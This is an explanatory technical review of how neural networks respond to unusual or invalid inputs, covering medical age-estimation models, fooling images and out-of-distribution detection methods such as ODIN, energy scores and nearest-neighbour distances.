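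To measure how unusual a test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The score was 0.5 if the two were indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separated them perfectly. They also measured how far each prediction was from the best constant guess, the output that would give the lowest training loss if the network had to ignore its input. The average distance shrank as test sets became more unusual. This held fairly consistently across the datasets and three loss functions.

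The best constant guess depends on the loss. Under squared error, it is the mean training label. Suppose the training set has three people, aged 20, 30 and 70. If the network answers c for everyone, the total squared error is

(20 − c)² + (30 − c)² + (70 − c)² = 1,400 + 3(c − 40)².

The second term is zero only at c = 40, the mean age. Guessing 41 gives a total of 1,403, and guessing the median, 30, gives 1,700. For any n labels with mean m, the total is a fixed amount plus n(c − m)², so guessing the mean always gives the lowest total. Under absolute error, the median is the better guess, with a total of 50 years compared with 60 for the mean.

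For a classifier trained with the usual loss, the best constant guess gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training examples. CIFAR-10 has equally many images of each class, so the guess is 10% for every class, which is as uncertain as the classifier can be. Drifting towards the best constant guess is less helpful when the classes are unequal. If 90% of the scans used to train a medical classifier are healthy, its best constant guess is "healthy" with 90% confidence. A noise image that made the classifier drift all the way to that guess would look like a fairly safe negative result.

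Kang and colleagues also looked inside the networks for the cause. After training, each layer's weights respond strongly to a few patterns in the incoming numbers, mainly those that valid inputs produce. An unusual input produces numbers that fit these patterns less well, so multiplying them by the weights gives smaller results. The input's effect shrinks over several layers, and most of the output then comes from the constants that the layers add, which are the same for every input.

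Suppose the last layer of an age regressor computes 40 + 5f₁ − 3f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are features from the previous layer. A face with f₁ = 6 and f₂ = 1 gets an estimate of 67 years. A strange image that barely activates either feature, with f₁ = 0.2 and f₂ = 0.1, gets 40.7 years. Almost all of the second estimate comes from the constant 40, even though it looks like a judgement about the image.

To check this, the researchers measured the signal in networks trained on digits and on CIFAR-10. The signal in the later layers weakened as they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs. They then calculated what the networks would output if the signal in a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the best constant guess. The signal also weakened in a larger ImageNet network when it was given sketches and artistic renditions. Networks with batch normalisation, layer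 normalisation or neither behaved similarly.

The paper also reports exceptions. In one, the researchers deliberately altered digits to mislead the network. These images were more unusual than ordinary digits, but the predictions moved away from the best constant guess and the internal signal grew stronger, probably because the alteration made the images more like patterns to which the weights respond.

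The other exception involved impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels and requires no attacker. Blurring faces moved a network's age estimates towards the best constant guess, as expected, but adding impulse noise moved them away. As this noise increased, the network predicted older ages and its internal signal became stronger. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. They do not test this explanation, but it shows how noise could accidentally resemble a feature that a network uses.

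A designer can also choose the loss so that the best constant guess is a cautious action. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each action: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the best constant guess is to abstain. On CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets, this network abstained more often as the images became more unusual. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, and its average reward on the unusual images was lower.

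### How both sets of results can be true

Predictions can move towards the best constant guess and still be very confident. If a ten-class network gives a clear digit's class a logit of 12 and every other class a logit of 0, its confidence is 99.99%. If noise halves the signal, the lead falls to 6 and the confidence is still 97.8%. At a quarter of the original signal, the confidence is 69%, far above the 10% of a uniform guess. Hendrycks and Gimpel's figures are consistent with this. Noise usually got less confidence than valid images, but much more than a uniform guess would give.

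Most of the remaining disagreement probably comes from differences in the inputs. Kang and colleagues mainly used degraded or unfamiliar versions of valid inputs, such as a noisy photograph of a car, which still have a correct answer. Their evidence therefore applies less directly to pure noise or a picture of a chicken. Blur and heavy noise tend to remove the patterns a network responds to, while images of clothing and typeface letters have clear edges, some of which match patterns in digits. An evolutionary search goes further by selecting whatever strengthens the response to one class.

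The size of the pixel values also matters. Kang and colleagues changed the content of images without making the pixel values ever larger, so their results do not conflict with the linear growth described in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*.

The effect of architecture is harder to assess because the experiments rarely change it alone. LeNet was easier to fool than AlexNet, but it was also trained on simpler images and had 10 classes instead of 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a search for a fooling image has to raise one class above all the others, which is harder when the classes include many similar dog breeds. The drift appeared in several convolutional designs and one text transformer, but these tests did not include a vision transformer, a newer type of image network.

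As the signal from an input fades inside a network, the output moves toward the best constant guess under the training loss. A classifier trained on balanced classes therefore becomes less confident, but a brain-age regressor trained with squared error predicts the average age, which looks ordinary. If a regressor also predicts a spread around its estimate, its best constant guess includes a wide spread. Consistent with this, Kang and colleagues found wider predicted spreads on more unusual images.

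### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Searches still find noise that image classifiers label with very high confidence. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the evolutionary search on AlexNet and two later networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They also tried a simpler search, also called SPOOF, which starts from a black image and repeatedly sets one colour value of a random pixel to a random number, keeping the change only if the confidence for a chosen class rises. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes and the number of images the search could try per class.

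| Network | Evolved static, 8,000 tries | Evolved static, 50,000 tries | SPOOF, 50,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.9% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 79.5% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.1% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

AlexNet thus seemed resistant to static in 2014 largely because the search had not run long enough. The vision transformer was much easier to fool with static than either convolutional network, but three networks are too few to show that its architecture is the reason. SPOOF's images were also almost empty, since it changed less than 4% of the pixels on average. The same search worked least well when it started from random pixels instead of a black or white image, so a noisy starting point does not by itself make fooling easy.

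Gupta and colleagues then added a class for fooling images and retrained only the last layer of each network. SPOOF, with up to 150,000 tries, still reached medians of at least 97%. The retrained layer could use only the features that the earlier layers already computed, which may be why AlexNet's median on patterned images fell only from 91% to 84%. Nguyen and colleagues, who trained a whole new network, had reduced it to 11.7%.

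Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, heavily changed valid photographs while keeping the network's original prediction. On CIFAR-10, the images became coloured noise, but a ResNet-18 network kept the original label on all of them with about 100% confidence, so rejecting low-confidence inputs caught none of them.

These images retained some information about the original object. A second network, not used to make them, still classified 48.5% of the most heavily altered ones correctly. When Borji instead added random noise of the same overall magnitude to the photographs, the second network's accuracy fell to about 15%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet photographs, the altered images were more specific to the network that produced them, and a second network kept the original label for at most about 10% of them. A confident answer to such an image therefore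 depends heavily on the search having had access to that particular network.

Much of the recent evidence on unselected noise comes from vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words. These tests record the replies rather than a softmax confidence, so their results are not directly comparable with the percentages above. *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025) asked several models to sort 1,000 ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise into the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The models declined to answer more often as the noise increased. Larger models often declined without being told they could, while some older and smaller ones invented labels unless the instructions offered "unknown" as an answer.

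A yes-or-no answer can leave the user unaware that an image has become unreadable. *What do your logits know?* (2026) includes an example, based on a single picture, in which two models had to say whether the picture contained a grey sphere as the researchers increased the noise from 0% to 100%. Qwen3-VL-8B switched from "Yes" to "No" even at fairly low noise, and Llama-3.2-11B answered "Yes" at every level.

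In a larger test, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaced every chest X-ray with a single noise image or a single photograph of a cat, and asked models whether particular medical findings were present. A comparison model that relied on the image alone answered "Yes" to 76.6% of the questions about the noise and 84.0% of those about the cat. The vision-language models that normally used the X-ray answered "No" whenever they answered, which a doctor could easily read as a healthy result.

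Other models gave answers that depended little on the image. LLaVA-Med-7B kept all of its correct answers when noise replaced the X-rays, and Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 87.1%. Such a model can answer a question about noise from the question's wording alone, regardless of how its image layers extrapolate.

One model, Gemma-4-26B, declined to answer 1,599 of the questions about the cat, usually with the explanation that there was no chest, but only 840 of those about noise. When the researchers supplied no image, it declined every question about whether a finding was present.

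## Tests of brain-age and bone-age models on invalid images

A classifier that receives noise may report low confidence, but most networks that estimate age from medical images return only the age, so the user has no other output to judge it by. Researchers have tested brain-age networks on blurred scans and unfamiliar types of scan, for which a correct age still exists. They have also tested a hand X-ray program on photographs of flowers and cars, for which no age is correct.

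### How researchers build and use a brain-age model

Brain-age models usually work on T1-weighted MRI, a common scan that shows the brain's structure in detail. Researchers subtract each person's real age from the model's estimate to get the brain-age gap. *An uncertainty-aware, shareable, and transparent neural network architecture for brain-age modeling* (Hahn, Ernsting and colleagues, 2022) cites studies that link a larger gap to weaker grip, slower walking, progression to dementia and earlier death. These links are why many researchers hope to use the gap as a general measure of brain health.

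Vakli, Weiss and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of head motion on brain age prediction*, built two brain-age models. They used scans of 32,897 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, excluding anyone with a history of cancer, stroke, heart attack or certain blood clots. Software cropped each scan, removed the skull and warped the brain to fit a standard template, so each position in the array corresponds to roughly the same part of the brain in everyone. The training set contained 26,897 people aged 44 to 82, with an average age of 64.

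The first network has four blocks of layers that detect patterns in small cubes of the scan and pass on increasingly coarse summaries. It averages the strength of each pattern over the whole brain, feeds the averages to 128 ReLU units, and combines their outputs into a single number, the predicted age. The second network, SFCN-reg, has seven blocks and also outputs a single number. Training minimised the squared difference between real and predicted ages. On 3,000 people whose scans were not used in training, the average error was 2.55 years for the first network and 2.17 years for SFCN-reg.

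A brain-age model can be less accurate on scans from a different scanner or age group. Vakli and colleagues therefore retrained part of each network on 361 scans of people with an average age of only 36, taken at their own laboratory in Budapest.

Brain-age models also tend to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's, and researchers often correct for this. In Valdes-Hernandez, Laffitte Nodarse and colleagues (2023), *Toward MR protocol-agnostic, unbiased brain age predicted from clinical-grade MRIs*, the typical prediction was 15.2 + 0.7 × real age, so a 30-year-old got about 36 and an 80-year-old about 71. The correction subtracts 15.2 from the prediction and divides the result by 0.7. This makes both predictions right on average, but it also makes any random error about 1.4 times as large.

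### Why a meaningless scan would get a plausible age

The original SFCN, described in *Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks*, has 40 outputs instead of one. A softmax turns them into probabilities, one for each one-year age interval, or bin. The age estimate is the average of the bins' ages, weighted by these probabilities, as in the face-age network described earlier.

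Such an estimate can't lie outside the range of the bins. With one bin for each whole-number age from 3 to 95, equal probabilities give an estimate of (3 + 95)/2 = 49. But the estimate is also 49 if the network puts all the probability on 49, or half on 20 and half on 78. A user who sees only the average can't tell a precise estimate from an uninformative one. The full list of probabilities would show the difference here, although noise may not produce evenly spread probabilities.

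Many brain-age networks have no bins. *Assessing the association between ADHD and brain maturation in late childhood* uses a version of SFCN that its developers trained on 53,542 people aged 3 to 95. This version ends in a single unit with no upper or lower limit, so it could in principle estimate an age of 400 or −20. It will probably still give a plausible age, because training has adjusted its weights and constants to produce numbers in the range of human ages. If an image had so little effect that the output was just the best constant guess, Vakli and colleagues' networks would return about 64 before the retraining in Budapest and about 36 after it.

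DeepBrainNet, the public model that Valdes-Hernandez and colleagues adapted, estimates an age from each of 80 brain slices and returns the median. This is a sensible safeguard against a few damaged slices. If all 80 slices are noise, however, the median is taken from 80 meaningless ages and will probably look more ordinary than many of them.

No one appears to have published a test of a brain-age network on pure noise or on an image with no brain in it. The network's design guarantees that it would return a number, but we can't predict the number from the design alone. Several models are free to download, so the experiment would be fairly easy, though the result could depend on the software that prepares the scan. For example, a program that removes the skull from scans might delete almost all of a noise image, and the network would then compute an age from an array of mostly zeros.

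Evidence may be lacking partly because researchers remove unsuitable images before running their models. Valdes-Hernandez and colleagues received 24,732 MRI scans of 1,727 patients from the University of Florida's health system. They removed scans that showed other body parts or only part of the brain, which were more than 70% of the total, and kept 7,062. The study's error figures apply only to scans that passed this filter and later quality checks. A hospital that ran the same network on every file would probably get ages for many of the removed scans too.

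### Scans of people who moved

Vakli and colleagues tested how blur affects brain-age estimates by running their two retrained networks on scans of 148 healthy adults who were not in the training data. Each person had up to three scans, one lying still, one nodding five times and one nodding ten times, with each nod prompted by the word "move" on a screen. Two neuroradiologists, who did not know which scans involved nodding, rated the images for clinical diagnosis as good, medium (still usable) or bad (unusable).

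| Rating | Scans | Average error, first network | Average gap, first network | Average error, SFCN-reg | Average gap, SFCN-reg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 129 | 3.67 years | −0.75 | 3.20 years | −0.91 |
| Medium | 109 | 3.79 years | +1.42 | 3.54 years | +0.97 |
| Bad | 198 | 9.35 years | +8.14 | 7.42 years | +6.09 |

The rows do not contain exactly the same people, so the researchers also looked at 35 participants who had one scan of each quality. For the same person, the bad scan produced a brain-age estimate 8.1 years higher than the good scan with the first network and 7.1 years higher with SFCN-reg. The medium scan's estimates were 2.7 and 2.3 years higher than the good scan's.

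Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the smaller shift. Among these 35 people, the first network's average error was 3.78 years on good scans and 3.58 years on medium ones. The average gap changed because the network's estimates moved from slightly too low to slightly too high, but the errors stayed about the same size.

Vakli and colleagues suggest that head movement raises the age estimates because its effects on a scan resemble those of ageing. Earlier studies found that movement makes the brain's grey matter look thinner, partly in the same regions that shrink with age. Vakli and colleagues didn't test whether their networks respond to this. A drift towards the best constant guess could also have raised the estimates, since the participants averaged about 30 and the people in the Budapest training scans about 36. But it probably isn't the whole explanation, because the first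 network's estimates for bad scans averaged 38, and both networks' estimates still rose with real age. Scans of older people moving their heads would help distinguish the two explanations, since the drift would make those people look younger.

FreeSurfer, a standard program that measures brain regions, also ran on all 198 scans that the radiologists considered unusable. It failed on only one of the 436 scans, which they had rated medium. ENIGMA, a model described in *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models*, estimates age from 77 FreeSurfer measurements instead of the image itself. This test gives little reason to expect that FreeSurfer would reject a bad image before such a model could use it.

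### Unfamiliar scan types and scanners

An MRI machine can produce many types of scan, which show the same tissues with different contrast. Valdes-Hernandez and colleagues wanted a model that could use any of them. They ran each scan through SynthSR, a network that generates a standard T1-weighted scan from other types, and then retrained DeepBrainNet on four types. The test set contained 1,514 scans of 264 other patients, including three types absent from training.

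On real scans of the standard type, the average error was 5.9 years. On T2-weighted gradient-echo scans, one of the types absent from training, it was 16.7 years. But the errors on the other two absent types were only 8.6 and 7.2 years, compared with 6.8 to 8.8 years for synthetic versions of the types used in training. So a model won't necessarily fail on every type of scan it wasn't trained on, and doing well on one such type doesn't mean it will do well on another.

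The researchers could not explain the failure. All the gradient-echo scans came from one facility and one scanner model, which was also absent from training, but the network did much better on other types of scan from the same facility.

For the gradient-echo scans, the predictions were less accurate than giving every patient the group's average age. Their correlation with real age was still 0.75, because older patients tended to get higher estimates. Correlation ignores whether all the estimates are too high or too low, so a researcher who checked only the correlation could easily have thought that the model worked. The age correction described earlier raised the average error to 26.5 years.

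The conversion step can also hide faults in the original scan. Among the outliers, Valdes-Hernandez and colleagues found a very noisy scan that SynthSR had turned into a clean-looking one before it reached the brain-age network. They concluded that someone has to check the quality of the original scans as well. An OOD detector that received only the converted image might also have accepted it.

Unfamiliar populations can cause large errors too. Hahn and colleagues trained a network on 10,691 people from the German National Cohort. Its typical error was between 3.5 and 4.6 years in three other samples, but 8.4 years in 179 people aged 18 to 28 from a Beijing Normal University dataset. The researchers present this as a test of the effect of ethnicity, although differences in scanners or scanning procedures may also have contributed to the error.

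Bos, van Nederpelt and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability and reproducibility of brain age estimates in multiple sclerosis*, isolated the effect of the scanner by scanning 40 people, 30 of whom had multiple sclerosis, twice on each of three machines within about four hours. They ran three public models on the scans and calculated the smallest detectable change, which is the smallest difference between two estimates that is too large to attribute to measurement error.

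| Model | Smallest detectable change, same scanner | Smallest detectable change, different scanners |
|---|---|---|
| brainageR | 2.1 years | 6.6 years |
| DeepBrainNet | 2.4 years | 22.7 years |
| MIDI | 3.2 years | 5.6 years |

DeepBrainNet consistently gave lower ages on the General Electric scanner than on the two Siemens scanners, even though it had by far the most training data of the three models, from 18 datasets. If a patient had one scan on each make of machine a year apart, an apparent change of 15 years could be entirely due to the switch. DeepBrainNet's estimates were very consistent on any one scanner, but this doesn't show that they were correct, because a network with fixed weights also normally returns the same age every time it receives the same noise image.

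Better training can reduce errors on unfamiliar but valid scans. *Brain Age Prediction* (2025) reports that more careful preparation of the scans, more varied training images and other changes reduced SFCN-reg's average error from 5.25 to 2.79 years on scans from an Alzheimer's study not used in training. On an Australian dataset, the error fell from 4.35 to 3.75 years. None of these changes gives the network a way to reject an image.

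### How a wrong age can pass for disease

Researchers expect a brain-age model's estimate to differ from a patient's real age if the brain is unhealthy, so an error can be mistaken for a sign of poor brain health. A gap of +8 years could mean that the patient's brain has aged early or that the patient moved during the scan, and the gap alone isn't enough to tell which. If a model estimated an age of 54.3 years from noise and the file belonged to a 50-year-old, nobody would find the 4.3-year gap suspicious.

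Gaps of that size are common in research. Bos and colleagues used brainageR and DeepBrainNet and found that the average gap was 4 to 5 years higher in people with multiple sclerosis than in healthy people. In Vakli and colleagues' largest paired comparison, of 54 people, both networks gave estimates about 3 years higher for medium-quality scans than for good ones, although a radiologist would have accepted either.

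People with some disorders also tend to move more in the scanner. Suppose a disease doesn't affect the brain's structure, but half the patients have medium-quality scans while all the healthy volunteers have good ones. If medium quality adds 2.7 years, the patients' average gap will be 1.35 years higher. Recruiting more people would not remove this difference, since the error always goes in the same direction.

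Vakli and colleagues warn that motion may have exaggerated the brain-age gaps reported in schizophrenia, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease. Motion could also hide effects. Studies have found that people with autism or attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder have younger-looking brains than healthy volunteers, but they also move more. If motion makes their brains look older, the real difference could be larger than reported.

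Researchers can measure head movement and adjust for it statistically. Excluding visibly bad scans is not enough, because one automatic measure of image quality was related to the gap even among the scans that the radiologists rated good.

Hahn and colleagues note that the gap between predicted and actual age can be large simply because the training data contained few similar people, so they built a network that outputs an uncertainty estimate along with the predicted age.

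### A bone-age program given flowers and cars

Bone-age software estimates the maturity of a child's skeleton from an X-ray of the hand. Doctors compare the result with the child's real age to look for growth disorders. Yi and colleagues tested a free web application from the company 16Bit. It combines several networks trained on 12,612 hand X-rays from two American hospitals, and takes an image and the child's sex as inputs. In the 2017 contest it won, its estimates differed from the radiologists' by 4.3 months on average.

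Yi and colleagues collected 50 images in each of eight categories: children's hand X-rays, children's elbow X-rays, adults' chest X-rays, street numbers, human faces, flowers, cars and houses. The application returned a bone age for all 400 images and gave no warning for any of the 350 that did not show a hand.

The test covered the whole application, so it also showed that no other part of the software checked the image. The website did not explicitly tell users to upload only left-hand X-rays.

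The average processing time was 1.1 seconds in every category. The application resizes each image to 500 by 500 pixels and then does essentially the same calculations whatever the image shows, so the processing time did not indicate that an image, such as one of a car, was invalid.

Yi and colleagues found that the network estimated children's ages poorly from elbow X-rays, even though these contain bones. The 50 elbow X-rays came from children aged 1 to 18, whose average age was 10.3 years, but the average estimate was 5.2 and the highest was 9.3. For 50 chest X-rays of children aged 1 to 5, the average estimate was 11.2 years, and 49 of the 50 estimates were above 5.

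The estimates were about five years too low on average for elbows and at least six years too high for chests. Since the errors went in opposite directions, no single correction could fix both. The large difference between the averages also suggests that the network was responding to something in the images rather than returning one default age for everything unfamiliar.

Yi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they used real age in place of bone age because they didn't have hand X-rays of the same children. But the two usually agree fairly well in healthy children, and a difference between them is unlikely to explain an average estimate of 11.2 years for children no older than 5.

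Such an error could mislead a doctor in the same way as a wrong brain age. Suppose someone mislabels a four-year-old's chest X-ray as a hand X-ray, and the software returns a bone age of 11. Anyone who opens the image will notice the mistake. But if the software sends only the number to the patient's record, a doctor may take it as a sign of abnormally early development.

The study tested only one free application. Yi and colleagues note that 16Bit also had a commercial version, Physis, which may have included a check for unsuitable images. Other products, such as BoneXpert, do have one. The result shows that a very accurate program can lack such a check, but it does not show how common this is among products in clinical use, including newer ones.

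Ordinary accuracy figures barely reveal the problem. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* considers a test set of 200 X-rays in which the error on one image rises from 4 months to 2 years. This would be a serious mistake for that child, but it would raise the average error by only 2.4%. Contests also don't test how a program responds to an invalid image, such as a picture of a flower, because they use only valid hand X-rays.

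The 16Bit model was also less accurate on hand X-rays in unusual positions. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022) reports that University of Maryland researchers rotated and flipped X-rays, changed their brightness, contrast and resolution, and inverted black and white. When they turned the images upside down, the average error rose from 6.9 to 45.2 months, and the average estimate fell from 11.3 to 8.2 years. All the other types of change also increased the error, except adding the marker radiologists use to label left and right.

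Turning an image of a hand upside down doesn't change the hand's bone age, so the input is unfamiliar but still meaningful. A 16Bit representative asked the researchers how often such images occur in practice. Samantha Santomartino, who presented the study, conceded that some of the changes were extreme, but said that rotated images were not uncommon and that milder changes had also caused errors.

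### COVID-19 classifiers and photographs of cats

Yi and colleagues also cite a 2020 report, *Can Your AI Differentiate Cats from Covid-19?*, as evidence that networks trained on chest X-rays can confidently diagnose COVID-19 in a photograph of a cat. This evidence is weak because the report was withdrawn. Improbable Research's *Dead Salmon Spirit* (2020) includes a June 2020 note in which one of the report's authors wrote that the study "has been retracted", that it was not about cats, and that nobody had presented it at the workshop named on its first page.

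The available figures come second-hand from the news article *Cats Cured of Covid*. According to the article, the researchers used 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. A standard network classified about 2,500 of them as COVID-19 with high confidence, and the researchers' new method did so for about 1,000. The standard network had only two possible answers, so it must have labelled the other 22,500 photographs either as COVID-19 with less confidence or as free of the disease. Even if the figures are right, they therefore don't show that it recognised those photographs as unsuitable.

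A version from July 2020 does not include the cats. In *Probabilistic Neighbourhood Component Analysis*, Mallick, Dwivedi and colleagues (2020) retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, then tested it on X-rays of shoulders and hands. In one example, both the standard network and a Bayesian one confidently classified a shoulder X-ray as COVID-19. They note that all the models are "forced to output some prediction", and argue that the confidence should at least be low when the input is very different from the training data.

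Their own method uses a network to turn each image into a short list of numbers, then compares a new image with the training examples. The closest examples have the most influence on the new image's class. This does not solve the problem by itself, because the method applies a softmax to the distances, so only the differences between them matter. Suppose there are only two training examples and a strange image is far from both, with a squared distance of 100 from the COVID-19 case and 105 from the healthy case. The COVID-19 case still gets 99.3% of the influence.

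Mallick and colleagues therefore average the similarities between images across several versions of the network with different weights. A strange image will probably be near different examples in different versions, which lowers the confidence. In their test, the method gave far fewer confident answers on the shoulder and hand X-rays than the four alternatives did, although it still had to choose one of the two classes.

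The training set was small and unbalanced, with 275 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 76 of other people. A model that ignored the image would therefore do best by answering "COVID-19" with 78% confidence. All the models were right on about 80% of the validation images. If those images had the same mix of classes, a model that always answered "COVID-19" would have been right almost as often. Mallick and colleagues found that overconfidence gets worse when training data are scarce, so a classifier trained on many more X-rays might be less confident about an image of a shoulder.

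## Detectors added to a trained network

A hospital that already runs a bone-age or COVID-19 network usually can't retrain it, but the hospital can run a separate test on each image and withhold the network's answer if the image fails. This doesn't change the network's predictions for accepted images. The test can use the network's outputs, its internal values, or a separate model of the images.

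### Scores from the logits

The simplest test rejects an input if the network's confidence, measured as its maximum softmax probability, is below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel used this score in the noise experiments described earlier. The test relies on valid inputs getting higher confidence than OOD ones, which happens less reliably when the two are similar. When Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC for detecting tweets was 80%, but for weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's, it was only 61%. Even so, five years after their paper, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described this baseline as hard to beat.

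Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, proposed a refinement called ODIN. It divides the logits by a large constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. It then calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would affect S, the probability of the predicted class, and moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises S:

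x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T)).

The network processes the altered image x̃, and the score is the largest probability, again at temperature T. One test used T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0012.

Raising the temperature T can change which of two images gets the higher score, although it never changes which class has the largest probability. Suppose a photograph of a dog has logits of 10 for dog, 9 for cat and 0 for truck, and a strange image has logits of 5, 3.3 and 3.3. At T = 1, both score about 0.73. At T = 1,000, the dog scores 0.3346 and the strange image 0.3337. For N classes and a large T, the score is roughly 1/N + G/(N²T), where G is the sum of the top logit's leads over all the others. G is 11 for the dog and 3.4 for the strange image. Liang and colleagues found that in real images, too, a valid photograph's top logit tends to be far above those of unrelated classes, even if one similar class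 comes close.

Moving the pixels helps because it usually raises the score more for valid images than for OOD images. The gain in log S is about ε times the sum of the pixels' absolute sensitivities, and this sum tended to be larger for valid images when the starting scores were the same.

ODIN often detected noise much better than plain confidence did. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, it reduced the FPR95 on Gaussian noise from 95.4% to 0.2%. But when Liang and colleagues trained the same type of network on 80 of the 100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD inputs, ODIN reduced the FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%. Even with ODIN, a different network trained on the 80 classes accepted 48.6% of uniform-noise images.

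These figures also depend on tuning. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each OOD source they then tested the detector on, although they report that the choice of tuning images mattered little. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) chooses ε using only valid images. This is more realistic for a hospital, which can't collect examples of a fault that hasn't happened yet.

### The energy score

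Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Suppose one image has logits 10, 8 and 8 and another has 2, 0 and 0. The leads are the same, so both get a top probability of 1/(1 + 2e⁻²), or about 0.79. Temperature scaling gives them equal scores too, whatever the value of T. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the level:

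E(x) = −T · log Σ exp(zᵢ/T),

where the sum runs over the logits zᵢ and T is usually 1. The name comes from physics, and low energy means that an input looks normal. The negative energy is the log-sum-exp of the logits, which is about 10.24 for the first image and 2.24 for the second. A threshold of 5 would accept the first and reject the second.

The logarithm of the confidence is the largest logit minus the log-sum-exp. Here, 10 − 10.24 and 2 − 2.24 both equal −0.24, so the confidences are the same. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a valid photograph and a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

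With a network trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score reduced the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%, but it also reduced the AUROC on pictures of textures from 88.5% to 85.2%.

The energy score works to the extent that training gives valid images a high log-sum-exp. Liu and colleagues argue that training does this by raising the correct class's logit, which usually dominates the sum. However, the training loss depends only on the differences between logits, so a network could reduce it just as much by lowering the wrong classes' logits. The loss therefore does not require valid images to have a high log-sum-exp.

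The energy score works well on images whose signal fades inside the network, because their logits tend to be small. It works poorly on inputs with extreme values. In the two-class ReLU example given earlier, the negative energy is about 4.6 at x = 4, the edge of the training range, and 12.5 at x = 20, so the input farther from the training data would be scored as more normal.

None of these scores can be computed for a brain-age network that outputs a single number, because it has no logits to compare. Several other detectors instead use internal features, which such a network does have.

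### Distances between internal features

The last layer before the output holds a list of numbers, or features, that summarise the image. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assume that each class's features form a bell-shaped cloud, and that the clouds all have the same shape but different centres. They compute the mean μ_c of each class c and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score of a new image with features f(x) is

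M(x) = −min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. This distance counts a deviation as more unusual if valid images vary little in that direction. Suppose there are two unrelated features with standard deviations of 5 and 0.5. An image that is 5 units from the mean in the first feature has a squared distance of (5/5)² = 1. If it is 5 units away in the second feature instead, the squared distance is (5/0.5)² = 100.

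Lee and colleagues improved the basic score by changing the pixels slightly, as in ODIN, and by combining distances from several layers. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD inputs, the two additions together reduced the FPR95 from 45.5% to 3.6%. Earlier layers often gave better scores than the last one, perhaps because they retain details that the classifier later discards.

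The bell-shaped clouds are only an approximation. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on each class's features and found that none followed a bell curve. They propose a detector that makes no assumption about the clouds' shape. It stores the features of every training image, scaled to length 1. A new image's score is the distance from its features to the k-th nearest stored features, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10, and the detector rejects the image if this distance is too large. Using the 50th neighbour instead of the first prevents one odd training image from making a similar odd input look normal.

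With the same CIFAR-10 network, the average FPR95 was 29.2% for nearest neighbours and 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. Scaling the features to length 1 was important for the nearest-neighbour result, but it discards their overall strength. The features (0.2, 0.1) and (6, 3) point in the same direction, so they are identical after scaling. If a strange image produces a scaled-down version of a valid image's features, the nearest-neighbour detector would accept it.

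The nearest-neighbour method doesn't need classes, so a designer could apply it directly to a brain-age network. To use the Mahalanobis distance, the designer could fit a single Gaussian distribution to the features of all the training scans, but those features should change with age and may not fit one Gaussian well.

### Trimming and reshaping activations

Some methods adjust the features before they compute a score. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, noticed that OOD photographs often produce extremely large values in a few units of the last hidden layer, which can raise a logit and make the image look normal. Their method replaces each value h with min(h, c), where the cap c is usually set so that 90% of activations on valid images fall below it. It then computes the logits and the energy score from the capped values.

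For example, suppose a logit is the sum of three features and the cap is 1. A valid image with features 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8 keeps its logit of 2.7. A strange image with features 0.1, 0.2 and 6.0 drops from 6.3 to 1.3, so it looks more normal than the valid image before capping but less normal afterward.

On a network trained on ImageNet, the cap reduced the energy score's average FPR95 from 58.4% to 31.4%. The researchers chose the cap using images of Gaussian noise, which produced a similar pattern of large values. Setting the cap too low removes useful information, and at the 65th percentile the FPR95 rose to 74.6%, worse than with no cap. The cap at the 90th percentile also lowered accuracy on valid photographs from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a designer can avoid this by using the uncapped activations to classify accepted images.

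This seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that unusual inputs produce weaker signals. Both can be true if most units respond weakly and a few respond very strongly. The two groups also tested different images.

*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its method, ASH, removes the smallest activations, often 90% of the total, and adjusts the rest. The idea is that a valid image has a few strong features that remain after the removal, while the score of an OOD image depends more on many small activations.

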